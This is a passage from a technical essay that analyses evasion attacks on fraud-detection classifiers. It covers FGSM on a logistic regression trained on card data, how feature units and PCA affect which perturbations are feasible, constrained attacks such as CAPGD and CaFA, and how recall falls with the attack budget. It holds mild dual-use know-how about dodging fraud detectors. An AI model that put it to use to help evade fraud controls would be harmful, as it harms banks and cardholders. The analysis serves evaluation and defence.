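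Five of the V columns (V3, V14, V17, V2 and V15) supply 42% of the fall in the score. Changing only these five lowers the score by 6.2. With a 50% cut-off, that is enough to flip the label of any fraud to which the model gives a probability of up to about 99.8%. V28 moves by almost seven standard deviations but supplies only 0.4% of the fall, so an attacker who wanted a less conspicuous record would leave it unchanged.

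These shares don't transfer column by column to Fok and colleagues' model. The signs recoverable from their printed record match only 17 of Verma and Dhar's 30 weights, and Amount has opposite signs in the two models. But it's hard to see how Amount could account for much of the fall in any workable model that uses these units. To account for a tenth of it alongside Verma and Dhar's other weights, Amount would need a weight of about 0.75. Adding 100 to a payment would then change its score by 75, and the amount would outweigh almost everything else.

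### What if all columns were standardised first?

If the columns are standardised, each weight must be multiplied by its column's standard deviation for the model to make the same decisions. In Verma and Dhar's model, this makes the weights for Time (3.36) and Amount (1.50) the two largest in absolute value, ahead of V3 (1.22).

An attack that moves every standardised column by 1 gets 40% of its fall in score from Time and Amount, compared with less than 0.1% before standardisation. Each payment's score is the same as before, and only the units of the attack budget have changed. The contrast between named and abstract columns in Fok and colleagues' record therefore depends heavily on those units.

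The weight on Time in Verma and Dhar's model may be an accident of training. Only one payment in 579 is a fraud, so a model has to keep the scores of ordinary payments low. The constant in this model is only −1.6, but Time subtracts another 6.7 from the average payment's score, so it may partly make up for the small constant. If the attack doesn't change Time, Amount still accounts for 17% of the fall in score on standardised columns.

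The fraudulent payment that Fok and colleagues print scores about 0.39 with Verma and Dhar's weights, just above a threshold of 0. If V1 to V28 stay fixed, making the payment 91 minutes later is enough to flip its label. Raising the amount by 65 instead would also flip it, because this model gives larger payments slightly lower scores.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection in R*, Shrestha avoided the problem with Time by dropping the column before fitting a logistic regression. Shrestha standardised Amount but left the V columns unchanged. Amount's weight was 57.8, the sixth largest of 29, and when an attack moves every column by 1, Amount accounts for 7% of the fall in the model's score. If Amount were in currency units, its weight in the same model would be 0.23 and its share of the fall would be 0.03%.

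The exact figure of 7% is unreliable. Shrestha trained on only 788 payments, half of them frauds, and the software warned that some fitted probabilities were numerically 0 or 1. This often happens when a model separates the training data almost perfectly, and such separation makes the weights large and unstable. The standard error on Amount's weight was 26.8, nearly half the weight. However, the change in Amount's share when the units change follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the quality of the fit.

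Researchers prepare this dataset in several ways. A course script from the University of Montpellier standardises every column, including Time and Amount. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) drops Time, removes some payments of zero and uses the logarithm of the amount. A step of −2.2 turns a payment of 19.73 into very different amounts under these choices:

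- 17.53 if the model uses the original units;
- 2.19 if it uses the natural logarithm, because the step divides the amount by about nine;
- −530.53 if it uses standardised amounts, because the step is then worth 550.

If Fok and colleagues had standardised every column and kept the budget of 2.2, Time and Amount would have changed noticeably. The attack would have shifted the time of the payment by 29 hours. V28 would have moved by 0.73 instead of 2.2, and V1 by 4.3, but the total change in the V columns would have been about the same, with an L2 length of 12.2 instead of 11.6.

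A payment can't be negative, so a realistic attack on a standardised model has less room than this. If larger payments raise the fraud score, as in Fok and colleagues' model, the attacker can lower this payment by at most 19.73, or 0.08 standard deviations. The median payment in the dataset is only 22, so many frauds would run into the same limit. Changing the amount can lower the fraud score much more when amount has a negative weight, as in Verma and Dhar's model, because the attacker then raises the payment.

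Retraining on standardised columns would also change the weights somewhat. Many implementations of logistic regression, including the default in the software Fok and colleagues used, penalise large weights. The penalty depends on the units, because a column measured in larger units has smaller values and needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The calculations above keep each model's scores fixed to isolate the effect of the budget's units.

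### Three meanings of "unchanged"

In Fok and colleagues' record, Time and Amount are nearly unchanged only in the sense that the changes are small compared with how much these columns normally vary.

Fok and colleagues used no mask, and the amount and time columns both moved by the full budget, although the word could also mean that a mask held them exactly fixed.

A mask that fixed Time and Amount would probably have made little difference to their attack. With Verma and Dhar's weights and the original units, the score falls by 14.83 with the mask and 14.84 without it, so almost every fraud that flips without the mask also flips with it. Fok and colleagues are therefore right to worry about the transformed columns, because locking the time and amount would barely protect a model like this if an attacker could set V1 to V28 directly.

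On standardised columns, the same mask would remove 40% of the fall and raise the budget needed to flip the label by two thirds. Researchers could measure the importance of the named fields by attacking a model twice, once with Time and Amount fixed and once with V1 to V28 fixed. Fok and colleagues report neither test. The result would still depend on the units, so researchers would need to choose and justify a scale for each column.

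A third possible meaning is that every original field stayed the same, including those that the bank used to compute V1 to V28. This can't be true of the record, because the same fields put through the same PCA always give the same components. If V14 moves from −3.46 to −1.26, at least one of the fields used to compute it must have changed.

A change δx in the original fields changes the components by Uᵀδx, which can't be longer than δx because the axes in U have unit length and are at right angles. The V columns moved by an L2 distance of 11.6, so the original fields must have moved by at least 11.6, in whatever units they had when they entered the PCA. If there were 40 of these fields, all standardised, the root-mean-square change per field would be at least 1.8 standard deviations.

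A readable field could account for most of such a change. In the earlier two-field example, the fields are the standardised amount and the cardholder's usual spending, and the axes are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. An attack that lowers both components by 2.2 changes the original fields by

−2.2 × (1, 1)/√2 − 2.2 × (1, −1)/√2 = (−3.11, 0).

Lowering both components by 2.2 means lowering the amount by 3.11 standard deviations while usual spending stays the same. If the standard deviation of the amount is 250, the payment has to fall by 778. If the second component rose by 2.2 instead, the amount would stay the same and usual spending would fall by 3.11 standard deviations.

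In the Kaggle data, Amount did not go through the PCA, but other readable fields, such as the merchant category, the country or the cardholder's recent spending, may have. V1 to V28 are "abstract" to the public, but the bank may know exactly which payment details they combine. Fok and colleagues' record therefore shows small changes in two fields and implies substantial changes in others that the dataset's owners have not named, whether or not a real payment could produce those changes.

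## Can the altered numbers be turned back into a real record?

An altered row of V1 to V28 describes a possible payment only if some set of original fields would produce those numbers. When the bank's processing is linear, a single matrix B describes it. Write x for the original fields, z for the transformed features and u for the classifier's weights on those features. Then z = Bx, and

score = u·z + b = u·(Bx) + b = (Bᵀu)·x + b,

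where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. In PCA, B is the matrix of axes Uᵀ, and subtracting the column means only changes the constant b.

The model is therefore also a linear classifier on the original fields, with composite weights Bᵀu. A bank that knows B and u can calculate a field's composite weight by multiplying each feature's weight by the field's coefficient in that feature and adding up the products. The composite weights may be very different from u. For example, a field can have a composite weight of zero even if every entry in u is large.

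A change δx in the original fields changes the features by Bδx and the score by (Bᵀu)·δx. A feature perturbation δz is feasible only if it equals Bδx for some δx that leaves unchanged the fields the attacker can't alter and keeps the others within valid limits. An attacker who knows B can also work directly with the original fields by applying the masked-attack formulas to the composite weights Bᵀu.

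### A successful attack that no payment could produce

Suppose a toy fraud model starts from two standardised fields: the number of payments declined on the card last month (x₁) and the amount of the new payment (x₂). The bank rotates them into

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,

and the classifier has weights u = (1, 1), a constant of −1 and a threshold of 0.

A payment with fields (1.5, 0.5) has features (1.41, 0.71) and a score of 1.12, so the model flags it. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.6 lowers the features to (0.81, 0.11) and the score to −0.08, and the attack software records a success. Reversing the rotation gives the fields (0.65, 0.5). The amount is unchanged, but the number of declined payments has fallen by 0.85 standard deviations. No new payment can lower that number, because the declines are already in the bank's records.

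The composite weights explain the result:

Bᵀu = ((1 + 1)/√2, (1 − 1)/√2) = (√2, 0).

The score depends on x₁ alone. If the fraudster raises the amount by three standard deviations, the transformed features z move to (3.54, −1.41), but the two changes cancel and the score stays at 1.12. A fraudster who controls only the amount can't change the score, so recall never falls. If a researcher edits z directly instead, recall drops to zero once the perturbation budget is large enough.

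Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation has almost the same effect. With u = (1, 0.8), the composite weights are (1.27, 0.14) and the payment scores 0.98. An attack on the features flips the classification with a budget of 0.54. An attacker who can change only the amount would have to reduce it by 6.9 standard deviations. If amounts average 88 with a standard deviation of 250, this payment is 213, and even reducing it to zero would lower the score by only 0.12.

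The same altered row can also be easier to produce than it looks. If x₁ were the amount, the same change of 0.6 in both features would require only a smaller payment, as in the earlier example with usual spending. With more fields, an attack that changes every feature may still require editing only one field. For example, a field that enters 16 principal components equally has a coefficient of 0.25 or −0.25 in each, so changing that field by four standard deviations moves all 16 components by 1.

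But editing only a few components can require changing many fields. To flip the toy payment by changing z₁ alone, the attacker must lower it by 1.12, which means lowering both x₁ and x₂ by 0.79. The number of altered V columns therefore does not indicate how many original fields an attacker would have to control.

### How the transformation limits the attacker

**Standardisation** keeps the columns separate, so each altered value converts back to one original value. Whether that value is possible depends on the field's limits. With the mean and standard deviation above, a standardised amount can't go below −0.35, because the payment would be negative. A count of payments with a standard deviation of 2 can only take standardised values half a unit apart.

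With a full PCA rotation, each perturbation also converts back to exactly one change in the original fields, δx = Uδz. However, a limit on one original field becomes a limit on a combination of components. Keeping each V column within its observed range doesn't enforce those limits, since a row whose components are all in range can still convert back to a negative amount.

**Dropped components** give the attacker more freedom, because many different changes in the fields produce the same δz. If the toy model keeps only z₁, the composite weights become (0.71, 0.71). The fraudster who controls only the amount can now lower the score by reducing the amount as far as it can go, because the discarded component had cancelled the amount's effect.

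An attacker who controls three continuous fields can reach at most a three-dimensional slice of a 28-dimensional feature space. The perturbation that FGSM computes will almost never lie exactly in that slice, but the attacker can search for the best one that does. Evasion succeeds if the editable fields have enough composite weight, and can be changed enough, to bring the score below the threshold.

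### Averages, counts and other people's payments

*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) separates raw features, such as the amount, card brand and merchant's country, from features aggregated over the history of a card or terminal. A new payment determines the aggregated features only in part or not at all.

Suppose a card has 20 earlier payments totalling €1,000, and the new payment is €400. If the bank includes the new payment, the card's average is 1,400/21 = €66.67. If the payment were €300 instead, the average would be €61.90. An altered record with an amount of €300 and an average of €90 is therefore impossible for this card, although each number is ordinary on its own.

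The link also changes the amount's effective weight. If the classifier has a weight of 0.01 on the amount and −0.1 on the average, the effective weight on the amount is 0.01 − 0.1/21 ≈ 0.0052. Reducing the payment by €100 therefore lowers the score by about 0.52, not by the 1.0 expected from the weight on the amount alone.

Some aggregates are not linear in the new payment. For example, if the feature is the amount divided by this average, reducing the payment by one euro lowers the ratio by about 0.011 for a €400 payment and 0.017 for a €100 payment. The classifier is then linear in its features but not in the original fields. A matrix of local rates of change replaces B, and the composite weights differ from record to record, so an attacker can no longer compute one direction and reuse it on every card.

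In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a feature that counts a card's transactions in the past 24 hours. An attack on the features might change this count from 5 to 12. To get 12 from real rows, someone would have to move the timestamps of several other transactions into the window, which would also change other aggregates. Melo and colleagues therefore perturb the raw fields first and then update the features, calculating them exactly where possible and estimating them otherwise.

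Lunghi and colleagues argue that standard evasion attacks are hard to carry out in fraud detection because they only produce target values for the aggregated features. The fraudster must then find transactions that give those values when the bank combines them with the card's past transactions, and such transactions are "extremely hard or even impossible to find". Knowing the history of every stolen card would help, but the fraudster still could not change it. The fraudster also cannot see some features, such as the average number of frauds on a terminal in recent days.

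This objection applies to arbitrary target values, but an attacker doesn't need to reach a particular one. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* reports a 13.6% success rate against a deployed production system for attacks generated with non-editable fields held fixed. Some attacks can still succeed under such restrictions, even if the restrictions rule out most of the attacks that unconstrained software finds.

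### Why the card data can't settle the question

The PCA matrix behind the Kaggle card data is unpublished, so outsiders can't calculate the composite weights or convert a change in V1 to V28 into changes in the original fields. Even with the matrix, they would need to know which fields a fraudster controls and which summarise the cardholder's past to judge whether a fraudster could make a given change. Fok and colleagues lowered recall by setting all the columns directly, and readers can't tell from the public file how many of the altered frauds correspond to possible payments.

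Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *FraudBench*, which compares attacks on four financial datasets. They found no meaningful rules to impose on the card data beyond numerical validity and used it as a control. Their results list 100% of the altered card records as feasible only because there were no such rules to break.

The file allows a partial check because Amount appears untransformed beside the components, V1 to V28. Anyone can calculate the correlation between Amount and each component. Since the components are uncorrelated with one another, the squared correlations add up to the share of Amount's variance that a linear formula in the components would explain.

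If the total were 0.9, the formula would predict Amount with a typical error of about 79, compared with Amount's standard deviation of 250. If one component had a correlation of 0.5 with Amount, moving it by two of its own standard deviations would shift the predicted amount by 250. An attack that did this without changing Amount would produce a record whose amount was more than three typical errors from the predicted value, unless changes in other components cancelled the shift.

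Correlations of this kind would make many altered records unlikely, which a check outside the classifier might detect. They would not rule the records out, because a few very large payments can dominate a correlation and frauds may follow a different pattern from ordinary payments. Weak correlations would not show that the records are possible either, because the fields behind the components could still obey rules that do not involve Amount.

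### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Malware researchers faced a harder version of the same problem. An attack on a malware classifier computes a list of features more likely to evade detection, but the attacker then needs a working program with those features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) analyse this inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the set of real objects the problem space and write φ for the function that turns an object into features. Several objects may share the same features, and some lists of features match no real object.

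They distinguish cases by whether φ is invertible and whether it is differentiable. If φ is differentiable but not invertible, the attacker can still carry the gradient back from the features to the object. A known PCA matrix is one example, since the gradient of the score with respect to the original fields is Bᵀu even when the bank has dropped components. For software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker has to search through changes to the program.

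Pierazzi and colleagues require an attack in the problem space to specify four things:

- the transformations available to the attacker;
- the properties of the object that must survive, such as a program's malicious function;
- the tests of whether the object looks plausible to a person;
- the preprocessing that the attack must withstand.

In payment fraud, the second item means the fraudster must still receive something of value. A one-cent payment might evade the classifier but would defeat the purpose of the fraud.

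Meeting these requirements often changes features the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the final record as x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. In the card example, lowering the amount also lowers the average. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score.

The problem also arises outside malware and finance. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that packet counts constrain the bytes per packet in a network record, so an attack that changes such columns independently can produce a record of traffic that no real connection would generate. The five attacks it tests do not account for such constraints.

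### Building the rules into the attack

Some invalid records are easy to recognise. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied an attack designed for images to tabular data, and values of a categorical feature called "State" reached as high as 247,739. A constrained version of the same attack avoided such values.

An evaluator can discard invalid records after the attack or prevent them during it. Zeng and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Their Lending Club loan data contains a fixed relation between the loan amount, the monthly interest rate r, the number of months t and the instalment:

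instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,000, the instalment must fall to 298.93. An ordinary attack changes the two columns independently, so the instalment no longer matches the loan. Zeng and colleagues' constrained attack recalculates the instalment after every step.

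They attacked a neural network on each dataset with a budget of 0.1 on standardised features, and counted the altered records that both changed the prediction and satisfied the rules. The averages over three runs were:

| Dataset | Discard invalid records afterwards | Enforce rules during the attack | Enforce rules and fix uneditable fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
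| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, discarding invalid records overstates the network's resistance, making it look almost immune, because the first attack was not designed to follow the rules. Using a mask to hold the uneditable fields constant didn't reduce the attacker's success. The published rates imply that about 2,830 records had their predictions changed with or without the mask, and with it, all of those records satisfied the rules.

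On IEEE-CIS, the mask removed nearly all feasible attacks. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the attacker can change the features the model relies on. The toy model is a simpler example, in which the fraudster fails because they cannot change the only field with any composite weight.

#### CAPGD and CAA

Zeng and colleagues' white-box attack builds on Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD), which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) developed in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* for neural networks on tabular data. CAPGD handles rules about which features the attacker can change, their upper and lower limits, their types, and the relations between them.

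CAPGD turns each rule into a penalty, an idea it takes from an earlier attack, CPGD. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The penalty is max(0, open − total), so a record with 12 open accounts out of 10 gets a penalty of 2, and a valid record gets 0. For an equality, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. The attack then follows the gradient of the model's loss minus the penalties, which moves the record towards both a wrong label and a valid combination of values.

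CPGD often achieved neither. CAPGD makes four changes:

- it halves its step size when progress stalls, instead of following a fixed schedule;
- after each step, a repair operation overwrites any feature that a rule defines exactly, such as the instalment;
- it starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget;
- it carries over part of the previous movement, known as momentum.

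The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first. If CAPGD fails on a record, CAA then runs MOEVA, a slower genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and selects candidate records.

Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on five neural network designs and four datasets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loans, and counted an attack as failed if it produced an invalid record. On the credit-scoring data, a design called RLN classified 68.3% of these records correctly before the attacks. CPGD left that figure unchanged, CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%, and CAA reduced it to zero. CAA reduced the accuracy of another design, STG, only from 66.4% to 53.6%.

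Records in the botnet data must satisfy 360 linear rules, and the gradient attack CAPGD failed against all five model designs. CAA, which adds a genetic search, still cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. A failed gradient attack is therefore poor evidence that no valid evasion exists.

For L1 and L-infinity attacks on a linear classifier, linear programming can replace penalties, repair and search if the rules are linear and the fields are continuous. Those three methods become useful when the rules include products, powers or categories, as the instalment formula does.

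#### CaFA

CAPGD needs someone to write down the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts many of them automatically from the training data, and its attack on neural networks has three stages.

The first stage looks for denial constraints, which are sets of conditions that can't all hold at once for a single record or a pair of records. In a bank marketing dataset, for example, a customer the bank has never contacted can't have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. The software accepts rules with a violation rate of up to 1% in the training data, so that a few faulty rows don't hide a useful pattern.

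The second stage, TabPGD, changes the record in ways that fit each feature's type. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features and switches categories as a unit. An optional addition freezes the least useful features one by one, so the final record differs from the original in fewer places. The third stage gives the altered record to a constraint solver, which frees some features and searches for values that satisfy all the mined rules.

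On a dataset of phishing websites, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how often each stage fooled a neural network and satisfied the rules:

| Attack | Misclassified | Satisfies the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPGD before the solver | 99.8% | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| TabPGD after the solver | 78.5% | 88.5% | 67.0% |

The solver made about a fifth of the altered records detectable again, but it more than tripled the share that were both successful and feasible. On the bank marketing data, that share was 28.4% for the full attack and 4.9% for ordinary PGD.

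In these results, a record is "feasible" if it satisfies the mined rules, but those rules reject some possible records and accept some impossible ones. On the bank data, 88.3% of genuine test records satisfied all of the roughly 5,000 rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues selected. When they corrupted records to break rules known to be true, the mined rules detected 75.1% of them.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also took 11 real phishing pages and tried to reproduce the altered features by hand. They evaded their own detector with up to about 55% of the pages. Adding the mined rules did no better than changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between different proportions of links.

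Other researchers have extended both ideas. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies CaFA to kernel machines, which include support vector machines. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also learns rules from data, but looks for one perturbation that works on many records. Without such rules, this perturbation is easy to find for a linear classifier because the best direction is the same for every fraudulent record. Rules make it harder to find. For example, the amount can be lowered by €50 for a €400 payment but not for a €20 one.

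Software could mine rules from the published components, V1 to V28, in the same way. An altered row that satisfied those rules would look more like the other rows, but the rules wouldn't show which changes a fraudster can make to the original fields from which the components were computed.

### What infeasible attacks are good for

Evaluators can defend unconstrained attacks as a worst-case test because the feasible perturbations within a budget are a subset of all those within it. If the best unconstrained attack can't flip a fraud's label, no feasible attack of the same size can. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a similar result for problem spaces in general, that an attack on real objects is possible only if the features can be attacked under the corresponding feature constraints.

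This argument is especially useful for linear classifiers because the best unconstrained attack on them has an exact formula. A bank can calculate recall under that attack and treat it as a guaranteed minimum without modelling how fraudsters behave.

The guarantee holds only if the attack is the strongest one within the budget and the budget includes everything a fraudster could do. Fok and colleagues' attack may not have been the strongest, so a stronger one could reduce recall below the 0.56 they reported. Switching to a different merchant or making a much smaller payment may also move some features far beyond a budget of 0.1 or even 2.2, and a result for small changes doesn't cover these cases.

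The success rate of an unconstrained attack may greatly overstate the danger. In the toy model with weights (1, 1), a large enough budget reduces the guaranteed minimum recall to zero, but no attack that the fraudster can carry out changes recall. Lunghi and colleagues warn that overestimating the threat is harmful. A bank may give up accuracy to make its detector more robust, and then face more false alarms or miss more ordinary frauds.

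Training on infeasible attacks can also help a model resist feasible ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on botnet traffic. None of the records produced by PGD satisfied the rules of the data, but all of those produced by FENCE, a constrained attack, did. On one dataset, an ordinary neural network detected none of the botnet records altered by FENCE, but it detected all of them after training on PGD's invalid records. In malware detection, training on unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit.

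Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the direction in which the attacks moved the records. On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved records in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In malware detection, the directions differed, and the unrealistic attacks also moved the records a shorter distance.

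For a linear classifier behind a full PCA rotation, a bank can calculate this similarity without running an attack, provided that the editable fields are continuous and the attack does not push them to their limits. The cosine between the best unconstrained L2 attack and the best feasible one is the L2 norm of the composite weights on the editable fields divided by the L2 norm of all the composite weights. In the toy model with weights (1, 0.8), it is 0.14/1.28 = 0.11 for a fraudster who controls only the amount. The feasible attack therefore needs an L2 budget about nine times as large as the unconstrained one, even if the amount never reaches its lower limit.

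## How far do fraud detection rates fall under attack?

In a white-box test on the Kaggle card data, Fok and colleagues cut the recall of a logistic regression from 0.92 to 0.56 by moving every column of the detected frauds by 2.2. They trained the model with scikit-learn on 80% of the payments and tested it on the other 20%. They added artificial frauds with SMOTE, which places each new record at a random point on the line between a real fraud and one of its nearest neighbours among the other frauds.

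Fok and colleagues used the FGSM code from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection of attacks and defences. They applied it only to the test frauds that the model had caught, replaced those records with the altered versions, and left the genuine payments unchanged.

### The payments behind the percentages

Precision fell from 0.17 to 0.11 in this test, while accuracy stayed at 0.99. Fok and colleagues don't report the counts for logistic regression, but these can be worked out from their results for a second model, a random forest. The forest's test set has 56,962 payments. Its table lists five false alarms, but the reported recall of 0.95 and precision of 1.00 make sense only if those five are missed frauds. Adding the 96 frauds that the forest caught gives a total of 101.

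Fok and colleagues also tried 36 altered frauds on the forest, all of which had evaded the logistic regression. If both models had the same test set, the logistic regression caught 93 of the 101 frauds before the attack and 57 after it, which matches the reported recall in both cases. (The stratified split that they describe would give 98 frauds. Catching 90 and then 55 of those would also fit the recall figures, but then only 35 frauds would have evaded the model.)

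A precision of 0.17 with 93 frauds caught implies about 454 false alarms. Rounding allows anything from 439 to 470.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 93 | 57 |
| Frauds missed | 8 | 44 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 454 | 454 |
| Genuine payments passed | 56,407 | 56,407 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 99.19% | 99.13% |

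The attack changes 36 of 56,962 labels, so accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points. Even if the attack hid all 93 detected frauds, accuracy would still be 99.03%.

The bank's staff might not notice the attack either. They would have 511 alerts to review instead of 547, a fall of 7%, and would learn of the missed frauds only when cardholders complained.

The recall of 0.56 was measured on only 101 frauds from a single split of the data, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.47 to 0.66. It applies only if everyone whose fraud would otherwise be detected carries out the attack. If only one in ten did, recall would be about 0.89.

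### Recall as a function of the budget

Since FGSM lowers every fraud's score by ε‖w‖₁, the original scores determine recall at every budget. With a threshold of t,

recall(ε) = share of frauds whose original score exceeds t + ε‖w‖₁.

A plot of recall against ε shows how the fraud scores are distributed above the threshold. Recall drops steeply across score ranges that contain many frauds and stays flat across ranges that contain none.

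Suppose the fraud scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the threshold is 0. Then

recall(ε) = Φ((3 − ε‖w‖₁)/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If ‖w‖₁ is 1.23, a budget of 2.2 lowers every score by 2.7.

| Budget ε | Fall in every score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
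| 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| 6.6 | 8.1 | 0.01 |

These values roughly reproduce Fok and colleagues' recall at budgets of 0 and 2.2, but many other distributions would too. Raising the budget from 0 to 2.2 lowers recall by 37 percentage points. The next increase of 2.2 lowers it by 44 points, and the one after that by only 11, because few frauds are still being detected by then.

### Why does recall stop falling at 0.56?

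In Fok and colleagues' curve, the detection rate falls steadily up to a budget of 2.2 and then stays at 0.56. They conclude that FGSM's effectiveness reaches a maximum on this model. In the normal example, doubling the budget to 4.4 would leave the model catching about 12 of 101 frauds, whereas at a rate of 0.56 it would still catch 57.

An exact attack on a linear classifier has no such maximum if features can take any value. Neither explanation that Fok and colleagues offer, anomaly detection or movement past the boundary, accounts for the 57 frauds still flagged, because their experiment has no anomaly detector and those frauds are still on the fraud side of the boundary.

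#### Zero gradients

A gradient that rounds to zero would produce a flat line, and this can happen in the toolbox's code. Snyk's *How to use the art.classifiers.classifier.ClassifierGradients function in art* reproduces part of an older version, which calculates the gradient for a two-class logistic regression by multiplying the weights by both class probabilities, p(1 − p)w, with a factor for the label.

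This is the derivative of the probability rather than of its logarithm, so it differs from the textbook gradient, (p − y)w. But for a detected fraud, the two point in the same direction, and both become zero once the computer rounds p to 1, because it then calculates 1 − p as 0.

On this explanation, the flat part of the curve is the share of frauds whose computed probability is exactly 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, 57 of the 101 frauds would need scores above about 37, which seems unlikely for an ordinary logistic regression. If the scores were normally distributed, with 8 frauds below 0 and 57 above 37, their mean would be about 42 and their standard deviation about 30. The 8 missed frauds would then have an average score of about −13 and an average logistic loss of about 13.

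Dividing all the weights and the constant by ten would then leave every label unchanged but cut the average loss on frauds from about 1.1 to 0.2. Training run to completion would therefore not normally produce weights this large.

The explanation is more plausible than this calculation suggests, because real fraud scores may be skewed, with the missed frauds just below zero and a long tail of very high scores. The software may also have used less precise arithmetic, since the altered values that Fok and colleagues print have the precision of 32-bit numbers. If it also computed the probabilities in 32 bits, they would start rounding to 1 at a score of about 17.

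Extreme probabilities do occur on this dataset, as the software warning in Shrestha's analysis showed.

#### Limits on feature values

A cap on feature values is a weaker explanation for the results than it may seem. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets no limits for this type of model unless the user supplies them, according to its documentation page *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn*. Fok and colleagues don't mention setting any, and every column of the altered payment they print moved by the full 2.2.

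If the attack kept each column within its observed range, a large enough budget would move every column of every fraud to whichever limit lowers the score. All the frauds would then become the same record, with the lowest score possible within those limits. The model passes most genuine payments, which lie within the same limits and score at least as high, so it would pass this record too. The limits could slow the fall in recall, but they couldn't hold recall at 0.56 for every larger budget.

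#### Labels, gaps and bookkeeping

The toolbox has another default that can produce a flat curve. Unless the user supplies the true labels, FGSM perturbs each input away from the label the model predicts. When the model already misses a fraud, the attack therefore raises its score, which can turn the miss into a detection.

If an evaluator attacked all 101 frauds this way with a huge budget, the classifier would miss the 93 it originally detected and catch the other 8, so recall would level off at 0.08. Fok and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only detected frauds, and it would not explain recall levelling off at 0.56.

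A gap in the fraud scores could also make the curve flat over part of its range. If no fraud scored between 5 and 10, recall would stay the same as the reduction in scores grew from 5 to 10. An error in the code that varied the budget, such as reusing the records made at a budget of 2.2, would produce a flat line of any length. Fok and colleagues don't describe this code.

Zero gradients are the best candidate, because they can affect only some frauds and their effect persists at larger budgets. But this is an inference from the toolbox's code and the shape of the curve. Anyone with the trained model could test it by counting how many of the 57 frauds the attack returned unchanged.

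### How the cut-off moves the curve

Lowering the cut-off makes a model catch more frauds under attack, at the cost of more false alarms. Suppose that genuine payments in the normal example have scores with mean −5 and standard deviation 2. Three cut-offs on the probability then give these results:

| Cut-off | Genuine payments flagged | Recall without attack | Recall after a fall of 2.7 | Recall after a fall of 5.4 |
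|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.02% | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

With a cut-off of 1%, the model seems almost unaffected by a fall of 2.7, but on a test set the size of Fok and colleagues' it would flag about 24,000 genuine payments. All three rows use the same weights. Comparing how well two models resist attack therefore means little unless both produce a similar number of false alarms.

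#### Class weights and oversampling

Balancing the training data has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. The full Kaggle table has 578 genuine payments for every fraud. If the logistic model describes the data correctly, training on equal numbers of each class leaves the weights unchanged apart from sampling error, and raises the constant by ln 578 = 6.4. Multiplying each fraud's training loss by 578 has the same effect.

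Every score is 6.4 higher on the balanced model than on the original, so an attacker has to lower it by 6.4 more to get below the same threshold. A 50% threshold on the balanced model is equivalent to one of about 0.17%, the share of frauds in the data, on the original model.

If the normal example describes a balanced model, its unbalanced counterpart has a mean fraud score of −3.4. With a 50% cut-off, it would catch only 5% of frauds before any attack. The recall a real model would lose depends on how many frauds score above 6.4. Comparing the two models at the same cut-off would make balancing look like a strong defence, even though moving the cut-off would have the same effect.

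The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) also raises the question of whether oversampling in general adds anything to a strong model with a tuned threshold.

SMOTE changes the distribution of frauds as well as the class proportions, though. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* expanded 369 training frauds into 213,236, so 99.8% of the frauds used for training were artificial. Interpolated frauds fill the space between real ones and leave out the extremes. This can change the weights, and therefore their L1 norm, as well as the constant. The flipping budgets could rise or fall as a result, so an evaluator has to recalculate them after oversampling.

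#### A balanced test set

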